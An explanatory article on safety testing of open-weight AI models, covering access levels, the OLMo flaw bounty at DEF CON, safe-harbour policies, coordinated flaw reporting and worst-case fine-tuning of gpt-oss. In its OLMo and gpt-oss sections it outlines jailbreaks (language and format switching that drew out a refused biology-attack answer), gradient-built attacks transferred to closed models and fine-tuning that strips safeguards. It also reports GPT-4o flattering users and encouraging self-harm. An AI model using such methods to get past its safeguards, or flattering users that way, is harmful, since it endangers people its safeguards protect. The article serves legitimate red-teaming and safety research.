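# Open AI models and shared safety testing: how developers, researchers and evaluators cooperate on released models

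## Open weights, outside testing and the idea of a public good

An AI model of the kind that runs a chatbot is a large file of numbers, called weights, that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. Training adjusts the weights over many examples to improve the model's outputs. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Many developers keep their weights private and sell access through a website or a programming interface (API). Others, including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish weights for anyone to download. OpenAI did so in August 2025 for the first time since 2019.

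Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLARE-AI*, a study of how people report critical flaws in AI systems, that developers cannot find every such flaw themselves, especially when customers use a system in ways its makers never considered. Once a model's weights are public, a university group or a rival company can run its own tests. Since every user starts from the same file, a fault that one of them finds is likely to concern the others. Publishing the weights does not settle whether testers share the work, who pays for it or whether anybody repairs the faults they find.

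### Degrees of openness and kinds of tester

A model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights, though the developer usually doesn't release the training data or training code. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code and documentation. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's service.

People often call every downloadable model "open source", but programmers usually keep that term for software whose licence puts few conditions on users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, illustrates the difference with Meta's Llama models. Meta releases them under a restrictive licence and supplies the code for running them but not for training them. Closed models also differ in how much access developers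 allow. Midjourney offers its image model only through its own interface, whereas OpenAI lets customers fine-tune GPT-5 (train the finished model further on their own data) without giving them the weights.

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. Red teamers adapt to what the system does, whereas a benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. Either kind of test is a first-party evaluation when the developer's staff carry it out, second-party when the developer hires or directs outsiders, and third-party when the testers neither work for the developer nor take its direction. These categories are less distinct in practice, because a tester who relies on a developer for funds or early access risks losing them. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, a working paper on the economics of AI tests, Esposito and Zhang (2026) observe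 that most of the organisations behind the leading test suites are tied to the systems they measure by employment, funding or access.

### What a tester can do with each level of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses terms from software testing to describe auditors' access to a model. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. White-box access means full use of the weights and of everything the model computes from them, and degrees of grey-box access lie in between. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. A closed service normally gives outsiders black-box access and published weights give them white-box access, but giving them the training data as well takes something like a fully open release.

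| Task | Closed service | Weights | Weights, training data and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose inputs and read outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fix the version under test | Only while the provider keeps it available | Yes | Yes |
| Repeat a test exactly | Seldom | Yes, given the same software and settings | Yes, given the same software and settings |
| Test the model apart from the filters around it | No | Yes | Yes |
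| Read internal states | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tune | Where the provider offers it | Yes | Yes, starting from the developer's own code |
| Trace a behaviour to its data | No | No | Often, with effort |

Fixing the version is perhaps the most useful of these for shared work. A downloaded file stays the same, whereas the provider of a closed service can change the model, or a filter in front of it, between tests, and the tester may never find out. Two laboratories that run the file with the same software, settings and random seed should get the same answers, apart from small differences caused by their processors, so each can check the other's claims.

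White-box access also allows stronger attacks. With the weights, a tester can compute gradients, which show how a small change to each element of the input would push the output towards failure. An attack program can then follow the gradients, whereas a black-box tester has to guess. This works most directly on images, because pixels, unlike words, can be altered slightly. For text, researchers use approximations or let the gradients suggest which words to swap. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to type. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, were built on an open model and then tried on the closed ones. Work on an open model can therefore reveal faults in models whose weights are unavailable to outsiders.

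Auditors read a model's internal states for a different purpose, to gather evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who suspects that a model panders to its users' politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect cases in which the model did not pander. With the weights, the auditor can train a simple classifier to predict whether the user is conservative or liberal from the numbers the model computes on its way to an answer. If the classifier fails, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to the user's politics. The example makes the method look somewhat more conclusive than it is. A capable model will usually encode the user's politics, and the auditor must then find out what the model does with that information. A classifier can also fail because it is a poor classifier, even when the information is there. Casper and colleagues describe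 these techniques as imperfect and still under development.

Fine-tuning brings out abilities that a developer has trained a model not to display, sometimes with only a few examples. Any realistic test of an open-weight model includes fine-tuning, since users can do it themselves.

To trace where a behaviour came from, a tester needs the training data as well as the weights. Audits of widely used training sets have found hateful material and images of child abuse that the compilers had overlooked. With the data, a tester can also check whether a benchmark's questions were among the training examples, in which case a high score may reflect memorisation. Code and documentation mostly save labour, because finding the right settings for a fine-tuning run can take a developer weeks or months.

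*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and describes its advantages: it works whatever is inside the system, carries fewer risks than stronger forms of access, and produces results that reflect how the system behaves in use. The last advantage matters for open-weight models, because a test of the weights alone provides little evidence about a product that adds its own filters. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have deep access, but they do not argue for publishing weights. They describe alternatives, such as an interface through which auditors run their own analyses while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or a secure room on the developer's premises. Their argument shows what outsiders can do with weights, but making the weights available to everyone requires a further justification, usually the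 idea of a public good.

### Why shared tests go unpaid

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others (non-rival) and nobody can easily keep others from using it (non-excludable). Public goods, such as street lighting, tend to be in short supply.

Suppose a safety test costs 100 to run and its results are worth 30 to each of ten firms. Together the firms would gain 300, or 200 after the cost of the test. But a firm that paid for the test alone would lose 70, so no firm does. If all ten split the cost equally, each pays 10 and comes out 20 ahead. But a firm that lets the other nine pay gains the full 30. This is called free-riding, and if enough firms try it, the test does not happen.

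In the same example, four firms could break the deadlock by paying 25 each, which leaves each with a gain of 5. If they agree that the test goes ahead only when all four pay, a firm that drops out saves 25 but loses results worth 30 to it. Three firms are too few, because the results are worth only 90 to them together and the test costs 100. The firms would still disagree over which four of the ten should pay. A single payer could also fund the test if the result were worth more than 100 to it, as it might be to a government, a charity or a very large firm.

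Esposito and Zhang generalize the point to benchmarks. Suppose a benchmark is worth V to society and its producer captures only a share α of that value, between 0 and 1. Society gains from further spending as long as each extra unit of cost adds more than one unit of value. The producer receives only α of each added unit, so it stops spending earlier. In the example, α is 30/300, or 0.1, and a lone firm would pay only for a test whose value to society is more than ten times its cost. They derive this shortfall from their assumptions, and how large α is for a real safety test is an open question.

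*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust to hold training data, treats the safety of AI systems as a public good. It predicts that developers will free-ride on one another's safety data, though this depends on how customers respond to safety. A company whose buyers pay more for a well-tested model recovers part of what it spent on testing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes underinvestment in safety even where every party recognises that all would gain from more investment. The *State of AI Ethics Report* (Volume 6, February 2022) lists regulation, private markets and community self-organisation as remedies, and concludes that no single one works in every case.

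### Weights, testing tools and findings

Open model weights, the tools for testing them, and the test results fit the definition of a public good to different degrees, but discussions of open AI as a public good often don't distinguish between them.

Weights are non-rival, since copying a file takes nothing from the person who already has it. They are less clearly non-excludable, because a licence can bar certain users or uses. Hardware excludes more people than licences do. A large model needs specialised processors, and one group cannot use a processor while another is using it. A student who cannot buy or rent the hardware can download the weights but cannot run them. Even so, the leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a release gives outsiders something that hardly any of them could have made.

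Attack programs and scoring code can be copied as freely as weights, but test questions become less useful with use. Esposito and Zhang call a benchmark non-rival because one group's use of it does not prevent another's, but their own model of how benchmarks age qualifies this claim. In that model, a question's power to tell systems apart is φ(θ − c)(1 − z), where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and φ is a function that peaks when the two match. The variable z, between 0 and 1, measures how far the question has leaked into training data or developers have tuned their systems to it. Publishing the questions raises z. A developer who trains on them, knowingly or not, makes the test less useful for everyone else. In this respect, a test set is closer to a shared resource that use can deplete, such as a fishery, than to a public good such as a street lamp.

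Replacement questions get more expensive as models improve, because few people can write questions hard enough. On micro1, a platform that hires professionals for AI training and evaluation, Esposito and Zhang found that the pay premium was about 28 percentage points higher on the hardest quarter of tasks than on the easiest. They would keep current questions in a protected pool and publish everything about the procedure, including who wrote the questions, how they checked for leaks, and when the set will be retired. The drawback is that outsiders cannot inspect the questions while they are in use.

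Findings are non-rival, since any number of people can know the same fact, but they are easy to withhold. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Eight coordinate with other organisations in some way, though recipients do not pass reports on by default. A researcher who finds a flaw that affects several companies' models has to report it to each company, on forms that range from 7 to 53 fields.

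Attackers can also read what testers publish. The provider of a closed model can repair a fault before it is published, and the repair reaches every user at once. Old copies of an open-weight model stay in use, so a published attack may keep working against them. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) take reassurance from computer security, citing the US cybersecurity agency CISA for the field's general view that publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers, who would often get the tools anyway. The comparison holds best when defenders have a fix to install. If no one yet knows how to repair a fault, publishing instructions for exploiting it may help attackers more than anyone else, so there is reason to tell the people who can act on it first.

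### What an invitation to test can contain

A developer who publishes weights allows others to test the model, but doesn't necessarily ask them to or help them do it. An invitation to test can include any of the following.

- Access to the model, which may be the public download or something better. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) distinguishes earlier access, deeper access and subsidised access.
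- Documentation, including the training data where possible and the results of the developer's own tests, so that outsiders can look where the developer did not.
- Permission, in the form of a licence that allows testing or a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith.
- Money, whether as fees, prizes or free computing time.
- A reporting channel, with clear rules on what counts as a flaw and on whether the reporter may stay anonymous (3 of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared allow it) or publish.
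- A promise to respond: to acknowledge a report, to say by a certain date what the developer will do about it, and to tell others whom the flaw affects.

Developers can offer some of these without the rest. A company that offers a prize without documentation pays testers to rediscover what it already knows. According to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, companies that take applications for early red teaming and hand out computing credits are making a useful start, but they still choose who takes part, and protecting all good-faith testers would reduce their control. Open weights reduce it further, since a developer cannot close the account of someone who runs the model on their own machine.

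### The claim that openness aids safety

The fullest statement of the claim comes from the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, which Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics held in San Francisco in November 2024. More than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists took part. In the proceedings, François and colleagues conclude that openness can enhance safety in three ways: outsiders can scrutinise models independently, people can build protections without waiting for the developer, and communities with different languages and cultures can help decide what counts as harm. They use "openness" to mean public weights together with interoperable tools and public governance. They also value the control that open systems give to people who build on them, because those people need not worry that a provider will change the model they rely on.

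According to the proceedings, benchmarks for images and for languages other than English are scarce, and defences are weak against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Safety tools also duplicate one another and often do not work together. These gaps affect users of open models more, because most closed services have some built-in filters.

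The scope is a more serious limit. The participants concentrated on unintended harm and on misuse by people with little skill. They left capable attackers, data poisoning and hidden backdoors for separate treatment, though these are the cases critics of open release rely on most. The hosts had also already coordinated an open letter in 2023 that called openness "an antidote not a poison". The proceedings are good evidence of what people who work with open models can do and what they lack, but they do not settle whether openness makes the most capable models safer on balance.

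Bengio and colleagues argue in the *International AI Safety Report* that releasing a model's weights lets more people study it, which makes it more likely that someone will find its harmful flaws, "though this is not guaranteed". The benefits grow when the developer also shares data, code and evaluation tools. But users can easily strip out safeguards, and it is difficult to monitor what they do. The report's writers say the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

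In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. In July, the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) put the lag at 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. One way to judge a release is by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that a series of releases can each add little risk but together increase it substantially.

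Nobody can undo a release. A hosting site such as Hugging Face or GitHub can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the file can keep it, copy it and post it elsewhere. This lets two laboratories test an identical model years apart, but it also keeps a dangerous model in circulation. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, suggests that a developer who regrets a release can halt downloads and offer a safer replacement, which slows the spread of the old version without ending it.

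A test that might change the decision to publish therefore has to come before publication. Both the *International AI Safety Report* and UK AISI describe staged release and audits before release. In a staged release, a developer gives access to progressively larger groups and watches what happens at each step. In the audits, outsiders get the complete model in advance. UK AISI's researchers' best guess is that such audits and careful selection of the training data are among the most important techniques available for open-weight models. They add that these audits should include deliberately fine-tuning the model for harm, because testing only inputs and outputs cannot measure the risk from a model that users are free to modify.

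## The 2024 flaw bounty on OLMo

The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit in Seattle, publishes its language model OLMo with the weights, training data and code. In August 2024, at an event called Generative Red Team 2, it let hackers at DEF CON, a security conference in Las Vegas, look for flaws in the model and paid those who found them. Over two days, 495 people took part, filing 200 reports and earning $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) describe the rules, the judging and the lessons in *To Err is AI*. The paper is an inside account, since several of them worked for the institute or for UL Research Institutes, its partner in safety testing, and judged the reports themselves.

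### What counted as a flaw

Security researchers usually look for vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. The organisers wanted to catch a wider range of failures. They cite two cases in which lawyers filed court briefs containing case law that a chatbot had made up. This harmed the lawyers, their clients and the courts, although nobody had attacked the chatbot. The organisers therefore defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. To state that intent and scope, they wrote a new model card for the event, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. They deliberately made ambitious claims in the card, presenting OLMo as fit for all common uses of a language model, and WildGuard, a second model that screens prompts and answers, as the barrier against harmful uses.

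A prize-winner who wrote about the contest for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives an example of such a claim: the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. One toxic answer does not contradict that, because the card allows for some failures. If the true refusal rate is exactly 95%, a tester who sends 20 such questions will see one failure on average, and two or more about 26% of the time. Four or more would occur less than 2% of the time, so four failures would be fair evidence against the card. This calculation assumes that the 20 questions are a fair sample. A tester who tried 200 and submitted only the worst 20 could make almost any model look bad, so the contest software recorded every prompt and answer.

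Each report had to meet three criteria: significance (does the problem matter?), evidence (do the data support it?) and consistency (does the behaviour contradict the documentation?). The panel started with quick checks and fully reviewed only the reports that passed them. It sent most reports back at the first check, usually because the hacker had shown one instance of a kind of failure that was already well known.

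Many participants struggled to understand what the panel wanted, and the panel changed the rules during the first day. It began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and reserved $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Hackers then submitted many jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards by disguising what the user wants. By the end of the day, the panel had stopped paying $50 for those. One security engineer was frustrated when the panel rejected his single prompts, then earned some of the $50 awards, and was frustrated again when jailbreaks no longer qualified. He kept talking to the panel and eventually won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. He earned $2,350 in all, nearly a third of the money paid out. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 awards.

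### One report from first prompt to verdict

The CSET writer also began with a jailbreak. The model refused to explain how to carry out a biological attack, but it complied when he switched languages and output formats within the request. He added some statistics to his report after the panel advised him on how to strengthen it, and he collected his first bounty. The organisers then required all submissions to be in English because the judges had trouble grading Japanese and Korean. The rule was understandable at a two-day event, but it excluded language-switching attacks like his.

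After talking with one of the organisers, he realised that he was supposed to attack the claims on the model card, so he looked for a use that the card seemed to permit and that could hurt someone. He chose legal advice, which the card did not mention. He first tried to get the model to agree with common legal misconceptions. This worked well, but he had to read each answer closely to see whether it was wrong. Next he asked about laws that did not exist. In one prompt he posed as a lawyer with a case about food trucks and asked for a summary of a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation". OLMo gave a bill number and described the bill's purpose. Any summary of a nonexistent bill had to be false, so he no longer needed legal knowledge to mark the answers.

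He submitted eight prompts with the success rate of each. The panel replied that the report was close to earning the higher bounty but needed 20 different prompts. He wrote 12 more, with other invented documents, and resubmitted. The panel accepted that OLMo failed to refuse requests for legal advice, gave incorrect advice and fabricated legal documents. It awarded him the grand prize for the best single submission. The institute added a warning to the model card that the model might give professional advice by accident and was no substitute for a qualified professional.

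McGregor and colleagues describe what is evidently the same report and note that another page of the institute's documentation, which the participants had not seen, already ruled out legal advice. The model did fail by inventing bills, but part of the gap between the document and the model's behaviour arose because the testers had been given an incomplete document.

### What changed, and what the organisers learned

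The changes made at the event were to the model card. The hackers also found jailbreaks that the institute's safety programme had not accounted for, and McGregor and colleagues expected the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit from the reports. They say the new warning substantially reduces the chance that responsible users will repeat the lawyers' mistake, but they give no measurement. The warning can only help people who read it. A company choosing a model for a legal product might well read it, but a lawyer using a chatbot that another firm built on OLMo probably would not.

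One problem was how the organisers had connected the two models. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it sent the request back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, rather than blocking the answer, and OLMo sometimes answered anyway. The panel discovered this more permissive setting only while processing reports, and participants could not see it. McGregor and colleagues conclude that documentation should cover the complete system as well as the model. This is particularly difficult for open-weight models, since each company that uses one can build a different system around it.

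They also question describing a model as good for everything and then excluding uses one at a time as they go wrong. A developer could instead list the uses it has tested and treat all others as unsupported. That would not prevent misuse, but it would tell buyers which uses have been tested. A shorter list would also make the judges' work easier, because reports about law, medicine or chemistry need specialists. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a developer who cannot judge reports about a use should consider prohibiting it.

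Most of the organisers' other advice is about labour. They had planned the event in three months, using four separate software tools, and managed it by running what was in effect a help desk. For an online contest, they would want a record of each submitter's past reliability, a way for submitters to label answers by hand, and published examples of successful reports. The 2025 contest on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was held online.

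The contest made little use of OLMo's openness. Most of the reports the panel accepted came through a web page where participants typed prompts and read answers, and a company with a closed model could have set up the same page. McGregor and colleagues' list of tools that participants lacked includes attacks that use the model's weights. Openness mattered more afterwards, when the organisers published the old and new model cards so that anyone can see what the reports changed.

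### Legal protection for testers

The hackers at DEF CON were invited to test OLMo. Someone who downloads the model and tests it at home hardly needs an invitation, since the institute has no account to close. It is harder to check whether ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini has the same fault. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that the companies' policies did not let researchers jailbreak those systems, even to assess threats to national security.

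*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published five months before the contest, says that to its writers' knowledge OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney did so most often. It repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its image model reproduced existing pictures, and it gave no warning or reason. The paper omits most of the other cases to protect the researchers. It is based largely on the writers' own experience and conversations with colleagues, and it acknowledges that this sample leaves out people already deterred by the risk. The paper is therefore reasonable evidence that suspensions happened, but only a weak guide to how often.

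In the legal half of their proposal, a developer promises not to sue researchers who follow its published testing rules. The main legal threats in the United States are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts bypassing technical locks. The developer would treat good-faith research as authorised, waive any conflicting terms of use, and confirm the researcher's good faith if somebody else sued. In the technical half, the developer promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, to offer a transparent appeal, and to restore accounts it closed by mistake. Researchers would stay within the agreed scope, avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone, and keep vulnerabilities confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

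One objection is that criminals will claim to be researchers. Under the proposal, protection depends on conduct, which a court can examine afterwards, so anyone who broke the rules would have no defence. That works for lawsuits but less well for accounts, because a developer must decide within minutes or days whether to cut off a user who is requesting dangerous material. The proposal suggests that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance and answer for any misuse of the access they grant. This would make protection for accounts workable, but it would bring back some of the selection that the proposal was meant to reduce.

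No company can promise immunity from prosecution. Generating certain kinds of images is a crime in some countries, whatever the purpose. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that it would not charge good-faith security researchers under the computer fraud law. But HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, told CyberScoop that the policy does not necessarily cover all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

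### Which developers have adopted it

OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the proposal. Cohere allowed stress testing and adversarial attacks on its API if testers disclosed their findings properly, but it made no explicit legal promise. The proposal's writers reported both in a March 2024 post for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, and noted that the scope of the protection was still somewhat unclear. Other companies protected research on traditional security problems, such as account break-ins, but not research on a model's outputs or behaviour. Meta and Anthropic also kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith, the clause that the proposal's writers most wanted to remove.

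More than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter supporting the idea, but in February 2025 Stanford HAI repeated the team's finding that none of the seven developers it reviewed offered comprehensive protection. In June *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also backed the idea, comparing it to the protection that security testers already have.

HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026, which its customers can adopt and display on their profiles. Customers that adopt it promise not to take legal action, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if third parties pursue them. HackerOne lists Anthropic among its customers, but neither its announcement nor CyberScoop's report names a company that had adopted the text. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's own disclosure policy covers tests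 done solely to find a reportable vulnerability, and limits testers to the minimum needed to prove one.

Adoption was still partial in late 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that developers could provide most of the protection by contract, without waiting for a law. In September, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) still treated legal protection as a possibility, even for evaluators working with a developer's agreement. The same month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary document at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The pledge may lead to more testing by evaluators that companies have agreed to work with, but it does nothing for outsiders who find flaws without an agreement.

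### Restrictions in open-weight licences

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* gives freedom from account closures as one reason so much independent testing in 2024 used Meta's Llama models. But researchers who download the weights still face some legal risk. Meta could revoke their right to use Llama 2 at its own discretion, or hold them legally accountable. The Llama 2 licence also ended a user's access if the model's outputs became part of intellectual property litigation, which would discourage researchers from testing whether the model copies protected work.

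Revoking a licence does not delete the file, so a hobbyist might keep using the model, but a university probably would not because it could be sued. The evidence here covers one developer and a model from 2023, so it shows that a downloadable model can come with such conditions, but not that most do.

HackerOne's safe harbour covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. So if a start-up runs a chatbot on a modified Llama model, a promise from Meta would not protect someone who tests the start-up's service. The tester would also need the start-up's permission.

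### A common report and a shared channel

In March 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by 34 authors, proposed a system for getting flaw reports to everyone who can act on them. Longpre and Appel (2025) summarise the paper in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. They start by observing that similar models often share flaws, so a researcher who reports a flaw to only one company leaves others exposed.

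Their standard flaw report identifies the system and the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, names the policy it violates, and adds tags that help the recipient set priorities. If the flaw concerns a model's outputs, the report should also state how often the bad output appears for the relevant prompts, because a language model may answer the same prompt badly only one time in ten. Including that figure would have prevented many of the DEF CON panel's arguments with participants.

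A new body, the Disclosure Coordination Center, would pass each report to the data providers, developers, hosting sites, app makers and government agencies concerned, then release it to the public after a delay. It would set the delay for sensitive flaws and handle requests to extend it. Longpre and Appel also want developers to offer flaw bounties that cover safety, because most existing bounties pay only for security problems.

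By June 2026, part of this existed as software. FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built after comparing 12 existing channels, has six required fields and shows others depending on the reporter's first answers. It can send one submission to several developers, coordinators and incident databases in a machine-readable format, or reporters can download the report and send it themselves. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and had red teamers try the form on real flaws they had found earlier. Reporters asked for a short form, while recipients asked for more detail. Developers in particular wanted to know which version of a model the reporter had used and through which product, but most existing forms ask only for the model's name.

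OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face and CERT, a long-established coordinator of software vulnerability reports, all helped to develop FLARE-AI, but Longpre and colleagues offered the public an early demonstration. FLARE-AI provides a form for reporting flaws and delivers the reports. The proposed Center would also decide how long a flaw stays confidential, which requires staff and authority as well as software. Meanwhile, companies have begun exchanging findings among themselves in the Open Secure AI Alliance.

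### Why a corrected model does not reach the copies

All of these proposals borrow from software security, where researchers report a bug privately, the vendor writes a patch, and users install it. This process carries over to models fairly well until the patch. A software patch replaces the faulty lines and usually leaves the rest of the program alone. A model has no faulty lines to replace, so its developer trains it further, which can change billions of weights, and publishes the result as a new file.

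The developer of a closed model can put a new version on its servers or go back to the old one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that was being downloaded from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month.

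Derivatives are harder still to correct. If W₁ is the original weights and D is the changes another company made by fine-tuning, its derivative is W₁ + D. When the developer publishes corrected weights W₂, the derivative remains W₁ + D. The company can repeat its fine-tuning on W₂, which costs money, or add D to W₂, which is cheap but may not preserve the correction. Repeating the fine-tuning may not preserve it either, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, as Casper and colleagues note. The company also has to hear about the flaw. Open models often pass through several rounds of modification in different countries, and the original developer may not know who holds the result.

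Most people who run old software would be better off with the patch, and many programs install it automatically, though plenty of computers still run unpatched programs for years. With an open-weight model, by contrast, the user's willingness to update depends on whom the flaw hurts. A law firm whose model invents statutes would benefit from switching to a better version, but someone who uses a model to write malware has no reason to install stronger safeguards. Bounties on open models are therefore most likely to lead to repairs when the flaw harms the person running the model. When the flaw helps that person harm others, a report can improve the next release and warn the companies that host the current one, but it cannot fix the copies that malicious users already have.

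### Publishing a flaw without helping attackers

McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that publishing a flaw can help attackers as well as users, and they leave open what a developer should disclose, when it should do so, and which flaws it must then mitigate. Longpre and Appel add that the risk is greater for flaws that transfer between models, because a report about one model can expose others whose developers have not yet heard of the flaw.

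The usual practice in software security is to delay publishing a flaw, typically for 90 days. For a hosted model, this may give the developer enough time to fix the flaw. For an open-weight model, it gives the developer time to release a new version and hosting companies time to switch to it or add a filter. Old copies remain vulnerable after the 90 days, so the delay reduces the harm but does not eliminate it.

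Keeping quiet also has drawbacks. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* describes researchers who were so unsure of the rules that they shared findings only with close contacts, which made the work harder for others to reproduce. Attacks also become public when there is no proper channel for reporting them. Longpre and colleagues found that many people post jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly, and that even experienced researchers have trouble finding out where to report them.

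How much an attacker gains depends on what the report contains. Publishing the legal-advice finding in full would carry little danger, since an attacker learns almost nothing useful from knowing that OLMo invents legislative bills. A working jailbreak is more useful to an attacker, but a tester can publish the type of failure and its frequency while giving the prompts only to those who can act on them. Other researchers then cannot check the claim straight away, so someone independent should hold the prompts and confirm the result.

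Publishing a jailbreak for an open-weight model may also add less risk than it seems to. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Anyone who wants harmful answers from an open model can use one of those and has little need for a jailbreak. The greater danger is that the jailbreak also works on a closed model, or on a hosted product whose users cannot access the weights. Testers therefore have good reason to warn the companies that run such models and products before publishing, even if they have examined only the open model.

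A developer that controls when a finding is published can use delay to suppress it. Anthropic's policy, for instance, supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing with the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that overly restrictive review terms can delay disclosure or discourage evaluators from raising concerns. Agreeing on a deadline before testing starts limits this risk if an outside coordinator, not the developer, decides whether to extend it.

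## OpenAI's gpt-oss: outside review before release

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate how much harm someone else might do with it. They also asked two organisations and an academic to criticise their method while the company could still change the method or cancel the release. Unlike the hackers at DEF CON, who had tested OLMo roughly as its users would find it, these reviewers had to assess a version that OpenAI never intended to publish.

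### What tests of the released version miss

Developers of open models usually report how often a model refuses harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that these figures apply only to the published version, which a determined attacker can download and train further. Tests of a closed model are a fair guide to what customers can do with it, because the developer controls what they can change.

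People who download an open model can remove its safeguards, teach it more about a subject, or connect it to tools such as a web browser. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so methods meant to resist fine-tuning can only make removing them harder. They also report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

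An ordinary test gives a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model solves 30% of a set of hard problems, someone with better tools, more attempts or more training data might get it to solve 50%. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) includes this caution about its own hacking results. In a worst-case test, the developer makes the model as dangerous as possible before measuring it. This raises the lower bound but doesn't set an upper limit, because a more skilled attacker may do better than the developer did.

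### The safety gap

Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, have tried to measure how much dangerous capability a model's safeguards conceal. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) defines the safety gap as a model's dangerous capability without its safeguards minus its dangerous capability with them. A large gap means that the safeguards hide the capability without removing it. A small gap can mean that the model knows little about the subject or that its safeguards never worked.

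Dombrowski and colleagues estimate a model's effective dangerous capability as a × c, the product of accuracy and compliance. Compliance, c, is the share of dangerous questions about biology, chemistry and hacking that the model answers instead of refusing. Accuracy, a, is the share of questions it answers correctly on a multiple-choice test of related but mostly harmless knowledge. They measure the two separately because the ideal test would need a set of realistic dangerous requests with expert answers to mark against. They know of no such set and think publishing one could be a serious security risk.

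As an invented example, suppose removing the safeguards raises compliance from 10% to 95% and leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. The gap is then a × (0.95 − 0.10), or 0.85a, where a is the model's accuracy. That is 0.34 for a small model with 40% accuracy and about 0.64 for a large model with 75% accuracy. The larger model has the wider gap only because its accuracy is higher.

Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap widens with model size in Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (weights), and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. If the pattern holds for newer models, tests of the released version understate the danger most for the largest models.

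The measure is rough. Each multiple-choice question has four options, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25% by guessing. If that model also answers 95% of dangerous requests, its effective dangerous capability is 0.24, although its answers would be useless. Multiplying the two scores also assumes that a model with the right background knowledge will give correct instructions, which is harder. These faults affect the size of the gap more than its direction, because guessing inflates the figures most for small models and the gap still grew with model size.

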